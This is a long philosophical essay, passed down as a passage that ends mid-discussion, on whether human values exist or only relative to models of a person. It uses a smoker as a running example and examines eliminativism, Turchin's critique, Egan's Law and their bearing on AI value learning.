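# Do Human Values Exist, or Only at Some Levels of Description?

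## What does it mean to ask whether a person has values?

Human values are the things people care about, such as health, family, honesty, money, and being left alone. In everyday life people use them to explain and predict one another's behavior. When a woman turns down a promotion, her friends say that she values her time with her children, and they expect her to turn down the next one too. Psychologists measure values with questionnaires. Economists work with preferences, a related but simpler concept, and philosophers since Plato have argued about how valuing something relates to wanting it. A less familiar question is whether values are real features of a person or just a manner of speaking. It arises because a person is also a physical object, which scientists can describe in several ways, most of which leave out values.

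### A smoker described four ways

Suppose a fifty-year-old man says he values his health but smokes twenty cigarettes a day. He has quit twice, for about a month each time. He eats well, wears a seat belt and sees his dentist. Tonight after dinner he lights a cigarette on the balcony.

A physicist could describe him as particles and, given their positions and momenta, the forces between them, and far more computing power than anyone has, calculate the path of his hand to the lighter. Nothing in the calculation would represent health or caring about it. The philosopher Catherine Wilson imagines an enquirer who sets out to doubt all values and is confident that there is no good or evil among the particles and forces of physics. The enquirer is looking for goodness in the world, not for caring in people, but a search for caring at that scale would also find nothing.

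A neuroscientist would describe the circuits in this man's brain. Nicotine boosts the brain's dopamine signal, and years of it have changed how his brain responds to whatever usually comes with smoking, such as the smell of coffee or the click of the balcony door. A 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog describes the psychological side of this change: long-term drug use leaves a lasting state in the person, which a cue turns directly into a motivation to take the drug. Neuroscientists do use the word "value" for some signals in such circuits, but they mean a quantity attached to an option at a given moment, which is quite different from what a man cares about over a lifetime.

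A third description is a long list of his habits: he smokes after dinner, fastens his seat belt in the car, and says "I value my health" when the doctor asks. In this description, that sentence is just another piece of behaviour to predict. In the discussion under *Humans aren't agents*, an essay about programming computers to infer what people want, Charlie Steiner imagines a model rather like this, in which several psychological parts together fill the role of "wants". The model could reproduce everything people say about wanting, although no part of it represents wanting.

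The last description is the one his friends use. He believes that smoking shortens lives and he wants a long one, but he also craves nicotine, and tonight the craving was stronger. "He values his health" belongs only in this description. It connects the seat belt, the dentist and the two attempts to quit, and his friends use it to predict that he would agree to a lung scan.

The word "value" does not appear in the other descriptions, but that does not settle whether he has values. The word "cigarette" does not appear in the list of particles either, even though he is smoking one.

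### The terms

A *model* of the man is any description that someone uses to predict or explain what he does, and each description above is one. Models differ in their *level of abstraction*, which is how much detail they keep and what their basic parts are. The particle model keeps every detail, while his friends' model keeps only a few attitudes. Each model also has an *ontology*, the set of things and properties that exist according to that model. The physicist's ontology contains particles and forces, and the friends' ontology contains beliefs and desires.

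Ontologies rarely translate neatly into one another. Steiner's *The AI is the model* gives the example of wanting to go to the gym, which is not a desire for a specific state of the atoms. Similarly, the smoker would be healthy under countless arrangements of his particles, and nothing in the particle model distinguishes these from the others.

The list of habits predicts the man's behavior well on an ordinary day, but it does not cover what he does on a fourteen-hour flight or after seeing a scan with a shadow on his lung. Those situations are outside its *domain of validity*, the range of circumstances in which a model predicts well. The friends' model better predicts his response to the scan because it can combine a new belief with an old desire. It does worse when he reaches into his pocket without thinking.

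This man's friends infer how much he cares about his health from his dentist visits, his seat belt use, his smoking and his failed attempts to quit. A quantity that we infer from observations but never observe directly is a *latent variable*. Calling his concern for his health a latent variable leaves open whether anything in him corresponds to it. Some latent variables turn out to track something real indirectly, and others only summarize the observations.

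A *preference* is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A person also holds a preference at a particular time. At breakfast the smoker prefers to go without a cigarette that evening, but once he is on the balcony he prefers to have one. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a person who would choose one apple today over two tomorrow, but who would also, today, choose two apples in 51 days over one in 50. This pattern is easy to understand, but the standard economic model cannot produce it because it discounts the future at a constant rate.

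A *utility function* turns a ranking into numbers. It gives each outcome A a number u(A), such that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Suppose that at breakfast the man ranks quitting above cutting down, and cutting down above carrying on. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, since only the order matters. The sizes of the gaps matter when he faces gambles, for example if he must choose between cutting down for certain and an even chance of quitting or carrying on. If his utilities are 3, 2 and 1, the gamble has an expected utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as cutting down, so he is indifferent. If they are 100, 2 and 1, its expected utility is 50.5, so he should take it.

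Some people's preferences can't be represented by such numbers. For the numbers to exist, a person must be able to compare every pair of options (completeness) and must prefer A to C whenever he prefers A to B and B to C (transitivity). If the smoker also preferred carrying on to quitting, his ranking would run in a circle and no numbers would fit it. Even when numbers do fit, we may learn little about him from them. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of someone choosing between ice creams, whose choices are consistent with more than one utility function and who may not mentally represent any.

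A person's *values*, then, are the things they care about that explain many of their choices and that they can be mistaken about. The smoker's preference for this cigarette over none explains one act, whereas concern for his health, if he has it, explains much of what he does in a week. He could also be wrong about having that concern. Perhaps he cares about not frightening his daughter and has always called this caring about his health.

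A person who says he is learning what he values, or that he was wrong about it, implies that there is a fact to learn. But a comment in the discussion of *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* points out that someone can reason as though there were such a fact when there is none, so we still have to ask when, and to what extent, the word "values" refers to anything.

### What drives him, what he endorses, what he would settle on

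People use the word "values" for at least three things, and the smoker shows how far apart they can lie.

One is whatever drives behaviour. By this standard he values nicotine highly, and his remarks to the doctor count for little.

A person's values can also be understood as what he endorses. In the classic treatment, *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguishes a person's motivational system, the considerations that move him to act, from his valuational system, the considerations that together with his factual beliefs yield his judgement of what to do, all things considered. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as defining a good life. The distinction reflects a disagreement between Hume and Plato. Hume thought that reason works out how to get what one already wants, whereas Plato, on Watson's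 reading, thought that judging a thing good is itself a source of motivation, separate from appetite and so able to conflict with it.

Watson describes two forms of conflict. A person may want something he doesn't value at all, like the squash player who, losing badly, has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Or he may value something somewhat but want it out of proportion to that value. The smoker could be in either position. Watson remarks that some activities have value for people only because they have an appetite for them, and he mentions tobacco, whose appeal is incomprehensible to anyone who has never craved it. So the smoker may sincerely consider a cigarette after a good meal one of life's pleasures, rank it below his health, and still smoke it.

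Watson requires a person's endorsement to have some influence on what he does, not just what he says: if a man were never inclined to do anything for his health, that would count against the claim that he valued it. But it is hard to determine what a person endorses. Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have coherent life plans, and notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. The smoker on the balcony may say, and mean, that a short life with tobacco is better than a long one without, and regret having thought so by morning.

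In the remaining use, a person's values are what would satisfy him on reflection. The encyclopedia entry on preferences quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defines "ideally considered preferences" as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full relevant information, in a calm mood and making no errors of reasoning. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, similarly proposes that something is a value, roughly, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He notes that this raises further questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from his actual preferences and circumstances. If the smoker were fully informed and calm, he might quit for good, or he might decide that cigarettes are worth losing five years of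 his life.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether this man values his health and both be right, because they mean different things by "values". Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence about the other. A brain scan that predicts his next cigarette is evidence about what drives him, but may not be evidence about what he would settle on after a month of careful thought.

### Why this is not a question about morality

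The claim that people have no values is different from the claim that nothing is really right or wrong, though the two are easily confused. The second claim belongs to moral error theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, error theorists think that people who make moral judgements are trying to say something true, but that these judgements are systematically untrue because the world does not contain what would make them true. The entry compares this view to atheism. A believer who says that God loves us is trying to state a fact, but the atheist thinks there is no such fact.

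The view goes back to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the statement that there are no objective values. (*Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he did not hold the theory in its present form, although the term comes from him.) Mackie called his denial a second-order view, about the status of moral values and how they fit into the world, and thought it independent of anyone's first-order moral opinions. A person could hold strong, conventional moral views while believing that they were only attitudes and policies that he and others happened to have.

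Mackie discusses a thought experiment by R. M. Hare that makes the separation clear. Values are built into the fabric of one world, while in another someone has annihilated them. People in both worlds go on being concerned about the same things. Hare concluded that there is no difference between the two worlds. Mackie disagreed, because only in one does anything back up the concern, but he granted that valuing could go on in the same way in both. Similarly, Wilson's enquirer, having supposed that nothing is good or bad, still has what Wilson calls a Normative Kit, a personal collection of preferences, emotional reactions and tendencies to respond. It is a non-evaluative fact that someone has such a kit.

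So the smoker could value his health even if error theory were true. It might also be an objective fact that selling him cigarettes is wrong, even if nothing in him corresponded to the word "values". Settling the status of morality would not settle what people value, because that is a question about people.

### Three answers, and who needs one

*Eliminativism about values* is the view that nothing in a person corresponds to the word "values", so a correct theory of people would not use the term. A more hopeful view is that each person has one stable structure of values, which better evidence would reveal. An intermediate view is that people do have values, but only relative to certain models of them, none of which is privileged over the others.

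*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) comes close to the idea of a stable structure. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an observer can infer a person's values from their other values as well as their behaviour. Steiner holds the relative view. He says people want things in the sense that "humans want things" picks out a useful class of models, but no unique function maps a person's physical state to what they want.

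The choice between these answers matters most to anyone who has to act for someone else. Suppose the smoker has a stroke and cannot communicate, and his wife must decide whether the nursing home should let him have cigarettes in the garden. Thirty years of behaviour favour letting him, but everything he told his doctor favours refusing. If he has one stable structure of values, she can be right or wrong about what it is. If he has values only relative to a model, she also has to defend the model she uses to interpret him. If he has none, she needs some other guide, such as his comfort or the instructions he left.

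Engineers who want software to act for people face the same choice on a larger scale. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the aim of learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system could make the world better for people than they could themselves. The essay contrasts this with imitation, which could at best match human performance. A system that imitated the smoker, for example, would buy him cigarettes. To do better for him than he does for himself, a system needs a target other than his own choices, and the three answers differ on whether he has one.

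## What is the case that human values do not exist?

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended the most drastic form of eliminativism in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), where he argued that beliefs and desires probably do not exist. If they don't, values don't either, since a person who wants nothing and judges nothing worth having does not value anything in the ordinary sense.

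### Desires as part of a failed theory

Churchland begins by treating everyday talk about minds as a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. The theory has laws, although people rarely state them. One is roughly that if someone wants p, believes doing q would bring p about, and can do q, then he does q, unless he has a conflicting desire or knows a better method. The smoker's friends rely on this law when they predict that he would agree to a lung scan. They infer his desire for a long life from what it would explain, much as chemists inferred molecules.

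But theories can be false, and the things they posit may then turn out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning wood gave off a substance called phlogiston, but they stopped believing in it when Lavoisier explained burning as a reaction with oxygen. Physicists kept the concept of temperature, however, because they found that in a gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Future neuroscientists could find that desires correspond to something in the brain, or they could stop believing in desires.

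Churchland expected science to abandon desires, as it abandoned phlogiston. He pointed out that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, learning, or how an outfielder reaches a fly ball. It has barely improved in twenty-five centuries, and it now explains less than it once did, since people no longer attribute storms to the anger of the sea. Its categories also don't match those of neuroscience, which does fit with chemistry and physics. He concluded that a theory with this record is a serious candidate for elimination, though this is a prediction about future science and not a proof.

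Folk psychology has a better record than Paul Churchland suggests. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (1985) that a theory of why people act need not explain sleep, and that folk psychology has changed, for example by admitting unconscious motives. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor described a stranger phoning from Arizona to invite him to lecture. Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight, and someone is at the airport to meet him. People use folk psychology to make predictions like this so routinely that nobody notices, and neuroscience still has no replacement for it.

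Showing that a theory is false also does not show that its objects do not exist. Ancient astronomers were wrong about what stars were made of and how far away they were, but the stars existed. Stephen Stich, who had defended a version of eliminativism, later argued in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) that no general rule settles whether a failed theory was about nothing or was a bad account of something real. So even if neuroscience overturned most of what people believe about desires, someone would still have to show that desires, like phlogiston, do not exist.

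### A robot that seems to hate blue

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a more concrete reason for doubt in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His imaginary robot scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at any patch whose blue component exceeds a threshold. People watching it would say that its goal was to rid the world of blue things, but nothing in its program represents a world with less blue in it.

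Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Each time the robot enters, it shoots the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. A machine that wanted less blue would shoot the projector. He also supposes that the robot carries a module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's code and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does, so it would probably conclude that it was on a mission against blue. People may be in the same position when they explain their own behaviour.

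The smoker sometimes behaves much like the robot, as when he reaches into his pocket without thinking. But the hologram test separates him from the robot. If his dentist retires, he finds another, and if his seat belt jams, he has it fixed. He changes the means and keeps the end, which the robot never does. Even his smoking is more flexible than the robot's shooting, because he walks to the shop when the packet is empty. Alexander's example is a good reason not to infer a goal from a run of similar actions, including one's own, but it is not a reason to think that nothing has goals.

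### Motives made up on demand

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, thinks people are very often wrong about their motives. In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), he argues that the mind has no hidden depths containing beliefs and motives for us to discover. He starts with Anna Karenina. Readers can debate why she threw herself under the train, but there is no fact to discover beyond Tolstoy's text. Chater then imagines that she was a real woman who survived and was asked why she did it. He thinks her answer would be one more interpretation, improvised on the spot, and that the same is true when any of us explain our motives.

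Part of Chater's evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In a well-known case, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's foot to the left, which controls speech. Asked to pick matching pictures, the patient chose a shovel with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, and a chicken with his right. When they asked him why, he said, with no sign of guessing, that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Chater thinks ordinary people explain themselves in much the same way. He also draws on experiments in which people's preferences shift with how the experimenter asks about them.

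The patient picked the shovel because his right hemisphere had seen snow, though, and his own explanation could be wrong only because there was a right one. The case is strong evidence that people lack reliable access to the causes of what they do. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's values by asking them, but people can be mistaken about their values, so we should expect mistaken reports.

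Chater also claims that nothing stable lies behind the reports, and this is the claim that threatens the existence of values. But he still has to explain why people are as consistent as they are. His answer is that each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, much as judges draw on precedents. If that is right, the smoker has no stored sentence reading "I care about my health", but he does have thirty years of precedents that make him likely to see a dentist. Someone could reasonably call that caring about his health. Chater's argument rules out a hidden text that a person consults, but it does not show that people have no values.

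### Turchin's four claims

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, made the most detailed case against the existence of human values in a 2019 essay for AI safety researchers. Many of these researchers hoped that an AI system could learn human values and act on them. Turchin argues that this hope depends on the unstated idea that each person contains a finite, stable body of information that predicts their choices and is morally good. He lists dozens of assumptions behind this idea and disputes each one. Most of his objections support one of four claims: values are not objects, they predict behaviour badly, they have no consistent order, and they are not good by default.

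He attacks the view that values exist, predict well, are consistently ordered and are good. These four claims need different evidence. Showing that values don't predict well is enough to refute the combined view, but it doesn't show that values don't exist. That conclusion has to rest on what he says about whether they exist.

Turchin's argument that human values do not exist is mostly about where they would be located. Values could exist, he writes, only if someone could pinpoint a region of the brain that holds them as explicit rules, and no one can. He compares the brain to an artificial neural network trained on text, which picks up habits that no single neuron encodes. Nor can a person's values be extracted and passed on like an mp3 file. Even a value that seems separate, such as "I like poetry", is useful for prediction only if one also knows whether the person reads or writes it, how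 often, and whether it is Homer or a girlfriend's poems. Turchin thinks that filling in all such details would eventually mean reproducing the whole brain. He adds that descriptions depend on the observer, just as a mountain with three summits can count as one mountain or three.

Having a location in the brain is the wrong test of whether values exist. A woman's knowledge of Portuguese is not a list of rules in one region of her brain, and she can't copy it to her brother, but she speaks Portuguese and he does not. By this standard people would have no languages, skills or memories. The comparison with a mountain is also of little help, because the height of the ground doesn't depend on the mapmaker, even if the number of mountains does. Turchin denies that descriptions of values are arbitrary. He grants that people's statements about their preferences are real and doubts only that "true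 values" produce them. But he considers just two possibilities, that values are a single stable source somewhere in the brain or that they are a convenient description. A third possibility is a structure spread across the brain that produces both the statements and much of the behaviour.

He also objects to the word "have". Most values come from parents, churches, schools and advertising, and a person can lose them and remain the same person, so he suggests it would be more accurate to say that values have humans. But people also learn their native language from others, and some forget it, yet it is still theirs while they speak it.

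There is better evidence that values predict behavior poorly. Turchin cites an experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of the students with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. It is hard to believe that the hurried students had worse values. Turchin also cites the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students assigned to be guards became abusive, but this is weak evidence because Thibault Le Texier reported in 2019, from the study's archives, that the experimenters had coached the guards.

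Darley and Batson suggested that many of the students were in conflict, because the experimenter was depending on them to arrive on time. They did not conclude that the students lacked values. Being late matters only to someone who cares about punctuality or about letting people down, so the effect of the hurry was partly due to the students' values.

Turchin's other figure comes from the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who put the highest attainable correlation between predictions of a person's behaviour in a new situation and what the person does at about 0.3. That accounts for 9% of the variation between people, which is very little for predicting whether this man will stop at this doorway. But prediction improves greatly when behaviour is averaged over many occasions. If single acts correlate with one another at r, the averages of two comparable sets of n acts correlate at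 nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With n = 20, r = 0.3 gives about 0.9, and even r = 0.15 gives nearly 0.8. Seymour Epstein made this argument for personality traits in 1979, and it suits values well because they are supposed to explain many choices, not each one. Even poor prediction would not show that values don't exist, since a person's blood group exists and predicts hardly any of his choices.

Turchin also points to behaviour that has nothing to do with values, such as reflexes or a sleepwalker driving a car. He sensibly says that nobody should infer the sleepwalker's preferences from the drive. But excluding such behaviour makes sense only if some acts express what a person cares about and others don't.

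His claim that values have no consistent order is largely right. People's values change between childhood and old age, and they conflict at any given moment. He imagines wanting a cake very much while wanting just as much to diet. The two desires cancel out and he does nothing, so an observer sees no sign of either. This is a serious problem for representing a person by a utility function, but it doesn't show that values don't exist, because the two desires must exist in order to cancel out. A person with neither desire would also leave the cake alone, but if the cake had no calories, only the person with both desires would eat it.

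People can settle conflicts between ultimate values without a common scale, though one reader of the essay argued that they need one, and that whatever the scale measures is then a person's only ultimate value. A government chooses between defence and hospitals through votes, procedures and old habits, with no agreed exchange rate between them. A mind might do something similar, with hunger winning in one situation and fear in another. Hunger and fear would still exist in such a mind, even if it were hard to describe with numbers.

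The remaining claim is that values are not good by default. Turchin notes that for much of history, people regarded human nature as a source of sin that religion or the state had to correct. Some people value cruelty, and Nazism was a value system too. Even harmless values can become dangerous without their usual limits. A fox in a henhouse kills every chicken because it never evolved a reason to stop, and a person who likes tasty food relies on a full stomach to make him stop eating. These are good reasons not to build a powerful machine that maximizes whatever people like, but they give us no reason to doubt that people have values, since nobody could value cruelty if nobody valued anything.

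Turchin is less of an eliminativist than Churchland, because he keeps wants, which Churchland proposed to eliminate. He suggests that researchers might work with "wants" and commands instead of values, since people usually know what they want at the moment, and he can tell from his cat's meows whether she wants food or an open door. He argues mainly against the idea that a lasting, orderly and benign set of values lies behind the wants, and his essay is often persuasive on that point.

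### Doubts about what people would settle on

A writer who posts as sunwillrise on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, later collected many objections by others and concluded more broadly that "human values" is not a coherent concept that matches any real division in the world. Most of the list concerns coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Several objections are about a single person. His mood when he hears an argument may affect whether he comes to trust it. Different experiences would have given him different values, and reward and punishment keep rewiring his brain. There is also no standard way to make him more intelligent, so those who do it have to choose which changes to make.

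Suppose the smoker takes a month off to decide about cigarettes. If he spends the first week with a friend who is dying of emphysema, he may quit and never regret it. If he spends it with a cheerful uncle who has smoked since the war, he may decide that a long life matters less than he thought and keep smoking. He is calm, well informed and sincere in both cases, so there may be no single choice he would settle on.

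One reply to this kind of objection, in the discussion under *Some biases and selection effects in AI risk discourse*, is that reflection can lead to different outcomes as long as they are good on average. This may satisfy someone who is deciding what to build, but accepting it means giving up the idea of one true set of reflective values, and someone still has to decide which outcomes count as good. Sunwillrise seems to me right on this point, or at least unanswered.

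It doesn't follow that people value nothing now. When another participant suggested that someone with no coherent preferences should hand over the contents of his bank account, sunwillrise refused. He explained that he did have preferences, including one for keeping enough money to live well, though they were probably inconsistent, so a clever enough opponent could exploit them. "Coherent" has a different sense here, since it refers to whether a person's preferences are consistent with one another. They may be inconsistent even if the concept of a preference makes sense, just as a witness may contradict himself without casting doubt on the concept of testimony.

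Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, observes that there is no clean boundary between wanting to sit down because of sore legs and wanting justice for the oppressed, since the same learning process in the brain produces both. If so, values are not a separate kind of thing from desires. They still differ in degree, because a concern for justice may explain decades of someone's choices rather than a single decision to sit down.

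### The eliminativist's own wants

Turchin wants to avoid a catastrophe, so he recommends that AI researchers replace the idea of human values or use it very cautiously. His recommendation therefore depends on his wanting something, a difficulty that a commenter raised under Charlie Steiner's *Humans aren't agents*. The commenter argued that anyone who builds an AI system wants something from it, and that someone who wanted nothing would have no reason to build it or to refrain. The commenter imagined a person who says it would be bad to build an AI that assumes humans want things. When asked what "bad" means, the person says it means failing to lead to what people want, and then has to explain "want".

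Churchland had faced a similar objection, that nobody can believe that there are no beliefs. He answered with a parody in which a vitalist, who thinks that living things contain a vital spirit, tells a sceptic that without vital spirit the sceptic would be dead and so couldn't be arguing. The vitalist has assumed his own theory of life. In the same way, Churchland's critics assume that only someone with beliefs can make a meaningful claim, which is part of the theory in dispute. The reply works logically, and he could say the same about wanting, that something moves people to build machines and a better science will describe it in other terms. But nobody has those terms yet, so for now an eliminativist about desires can't explain why one design is worse than another without using the vocabulary he rejects.

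Steiner denies only that people "Really Want" things, by which he means having one privileged set of wants. He doesn't deny that they want things, so his reply does not depend on future science. When he calls a design bad, he is judging it by his ordinary wants, as he currently understands himself. The commenter largely accepted this, agreeing that nobody could identify such a privileged want directly from a physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy.

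The commenter also argued that a purely mechanical model of people leaves out too much. Someone who modelled humans as complicated thermostats would never predict that one of them would write an essay comparing humans to thermostats. Steiner answered that a sufficiently detailed model might predict this, even if no part of it represented wanting. The commenter agreed that this was possible with enough computing power, but pointed out that people don't have it. People can predict that Kasparov will beat a random opponent, but not which moves he will make, because they know he is trying to win and is good at chess.

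So neither of them would drop the word "want". They differed more over whether ordinary wanting is enough to guide a decision. Steiner imagined an opponent who says that he will eventually choose something, or program a machine to choose it, and that this will determine what he Really Wanted. Steiner answered that "whatever I do is what I wanted to do" doesn't help someone who is still deciding. The smoker on his balcony could say it whether he lit the cigarette or threw the packet away.

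## Does the principle that "it all adds up to normality" save values?

Someone who doubts that desires exist still expects a friend who wants coffee to walk towards the café, and the friend usually does. No later discovery about her brain could change the fact that she went. Writers on LessWrong often put this as "it all adds up to normality", and it is a natural reply to eliminativism. How much it shows about values depends on what counts as normality.

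### From a novel to a law

The phrase comes from Greg Egan's 1992 science fiction novel *Quarantine*, whose plot depends on quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky borrowed it in 2008 and called it Egan's Law. He was defending the many-worlds interpretation, on which the universe constantly splits into branches, and some of his readers had begun to worry about their other selves, for example that fastening a seat belt in this branch might make another self more likely to unfasten his. Yudkowsky replied that apples did not stop falling when Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Likewise, if many-worlds is true, it was true all along, and it has always produced ordinary life.

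The LessWrong wiki entry *Egan's law* applies the phrase to explanations that add to our understanding without changing what we already know to be true. It also mentions a weaker extension to ethics, where a theory should generally explain why people shouldn't eat babies. Yudkowsky relied on this extension in *Changing Your Metaethics* (2008). He expected a correct account of morality to add up to "moral normality", so that a person who changed his mind about what makes killing wrong would still pull a child off the train tracks.

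A writer called orthonormal later turned the phrase into advice about behaviour. *Adding Up To Normality* (2020) describes an airline passenger who learns mid-flight that he has misunderstood what keeps planes in the air. He has no reason to panic, since something is clearly holding this one up. Orthonormal had felt a similar panic about losing a religion and perhaps becoming a nihilist, and dealt with it by promising to change moral rules one at a time, and only after sober reflection. A commenter objected that the post combined the scientific claim that a true theory must fit everything observed so far with the practical claim that people shouldn't change their behaviour much when their picture of the world changes. Only the scientific claim bears on whether values exist, because people can sensibly follow the practical one while unsure whether they value anything.

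Yudkowsky came closest to applying the principle to values in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and despair, or they could accept that heat is made of moving particles and go on valuing it, which is what he recommends. Someone in the discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* makes the same point by saying that we didn't stop valuing people when we found out that they are collections of atoms.

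But Yudkowsky presents this as a recommendation, not a description, and he admits that consistency doesn't require it. A person who had erased every feeling about warmth would be just as consistent. For most of the article, he takes for granted that people care about things and asks what those things are made of. He briefly discusses wanting itself. Experiments show that people's preferences are inconsistent, so people don't strictly have utility functions, but he thinks it is better to extract some reasonably coherent preferences from these than to conclude that nobody wants anything. That is good advice for people who want things, but it doesn't provide evidence that people want anything.

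### The argument in four steps

None of these writers gives a full argument from Egan's Law to the existence of values, so the following is a reconstruction.

1. People successfully predict and explain one another by ascribing values.
2. A true theory of people must account for that success.
3. So something in the true theory accounts for it.
4. That something is what the word "values" refers to.

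Step 1 has to be about real success, because a description can feel accurate without predicting anything. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students a personality sketch supposedly based on a test they had taken. On average they rated the sketches about 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, but every student had received the same sketch, which Forer had compiled mostly from an astrology book. A true theory must explain those ratings, but it would do so by describing how people read vague sentences about themselves. The argument would fail at step 1 if ascribing values were like this, but ascribing values yields predictions that can fail. The smoker's friends, for example, would be plainly wrong if he refused the lung scan.

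Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. If the predictions succeed, and a true theory must account for their success, then the true theory must describe something in the world that explains it. But that could be almost anything. It might be a single structure in the smoker's brain, or hundreds of separate habits that usually lead him toward the same choice. Part of it might even lie in other people, who hold him to what he said yesterday.

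In *Egan's Theorem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that he thought Egan's Law ought to be a theorem. Under this theorem, if some data contain a strong enough pattern, every model of the data either has a particular property corresponding to that pattern or is wrong or incomplete. The property would have to be more interesting than just predicting the pattern. Applied to people, such a theorem might show that any complete theory of the smoker contains something with the structure of a concern for health, even if the theorist had never heard of health. Wentworth asked whether anyone knew of a theorem like this. One commenter doubted that there was one, because a new theory can agree with an old one about all the data without having any simple relationship to it. Wentworth expected a simple relationship whenever the old theory was simple, but neither had a proof.

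Egan's Law doesn't let us skip these steps, because it applies to "he values his health" only if that sentence is true. The LessWrong user Esar examined a strict version of the law in *Adding up to normality*. On this version, for every true sentence *a* in ordinary language, a true theory contains a sentence α such that *a* is true if and only if α is. For instance, "the apple is green" goes with a sentence about the wavelengths of light that the apple reflects. So if the man really values his health, the true theory has a counterpart for that. But an eliminativist denies that he does, and someone has to settle that dispute before the law applies.

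Several people replied to Esar that a theory only has to preserve observations. A stick in a glass of water looks bent, and a good theory explains why it looks bent even though it is straight. An eliminativist can therefore comply with the law by saying that people only seem to have values and explaining why they seem to. Esar, who was thinking of free will, concluded that a law of this kind protects only appearances, which seems right. The four-step argument does better because it starts from successful predictions, which an eliminativist can accept, but it then depends on step 4 to reach its conclusion.

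Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 without a further premise about reference, perhaps that a word refers to whatever explains the success of the people who use it. The history of science contains clear counterexamples to that premise.

### Words that survived and words that didn't

Chemists who believed in phlogiston made many correct predictions. They expected a candle under a glass jar to go out, because they thought the air in the jar could absorb only so much phlogiston. They also expected to get metal by heating ore with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston and would pass it to the ore. Modern chemistry explains both results. The candle uses up oxygen, and the charcoal removes oxygen from the ore. So steps 1 to 3 also hold for phlogiston. But chemists did not conclude that "phlogiston" had been a name for oxygen, because burning things were supposed to give off phlogiston,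 and they take in oxygen.

Heat had a different history. Many eighteenth-century physicists thought it was a weightless fluid, caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones. This theory also worked well. If someone mixes a litre of water at 80°C with a litre at 20°C, the caloric spreads out evenly and the mixture settles at 50°C. Later physicists replaced the fluid with energy, and their theory had to give the same answer, which it did. They gave up caloric partly because it was supposed to be impossible to create, whereas Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery. But they kept heat and temperature, since moving particles do nearly everything people expected heat to do, including melting ice.

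Solidity survived too, although the physicist Arthur Eddington alarmed some readers in 1928 by describing his table as mostly empty space. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied that people learn what "solid" means from things like tables, so it is hard to understand what someone means by saying that a table isn't solid. Physicists can explain why a plate doesn't fall through a table. People had to give up only the idea that a solid thing has no gaps.

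Biologists stopped believing in a vital spirit, but wounds still heal and biologists still distinguish living things from dead ones. Witches are a harder case, because the women villagers accused did exist, and so did the sick children and failed harvests blamed on them. But a witch was someone who could cause illness by magic, and none of the women could, so there were no witches.

In most of these cases, people kept an everyday word ("heat", "burning", "alive") and dropped a theoretical one ("caloric", "phlogiston", "vital spirit"). Arbital similarly recommends that anyone who had come to value caloric go back to the feeling for warmth that came before the theory, rather than look for the nearest thing to a fluid. But "witch" was also an everyday word, so familiarity isn't enough for a word to survive. There also has to be something that does most of what people expected of the thing the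 word named.

People use "values" in both an everyday and a more theoretical sense. In the everyday sense, the smoker cares about his health, and this helps explain why he goes to the dentist and wears a seat belt. The theoretical claim is that his caring comes from a consistent list stored somewhere in his brain. Turchin objects mainly to the list, and he may well be right. But the everyday claim can be true without the list, just as kettles were still hot after physicists disproved caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be.

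### What would "values" refer to?

It is still unclear how closely something must fit the causal role we associate with a word for the word to refer to it. When Stich gave up eliminativism, he concluded that its supporters had been assuming an answer without stating it. In *Deconstructing the Mind*, he traced his own assumption to David Lewis, who held that a theory's terms refer to whatever plays the causal roles the theory describes. On this view, if psychology is wrong about most of those roles, nothing plays them and "desire" refers to nothing.

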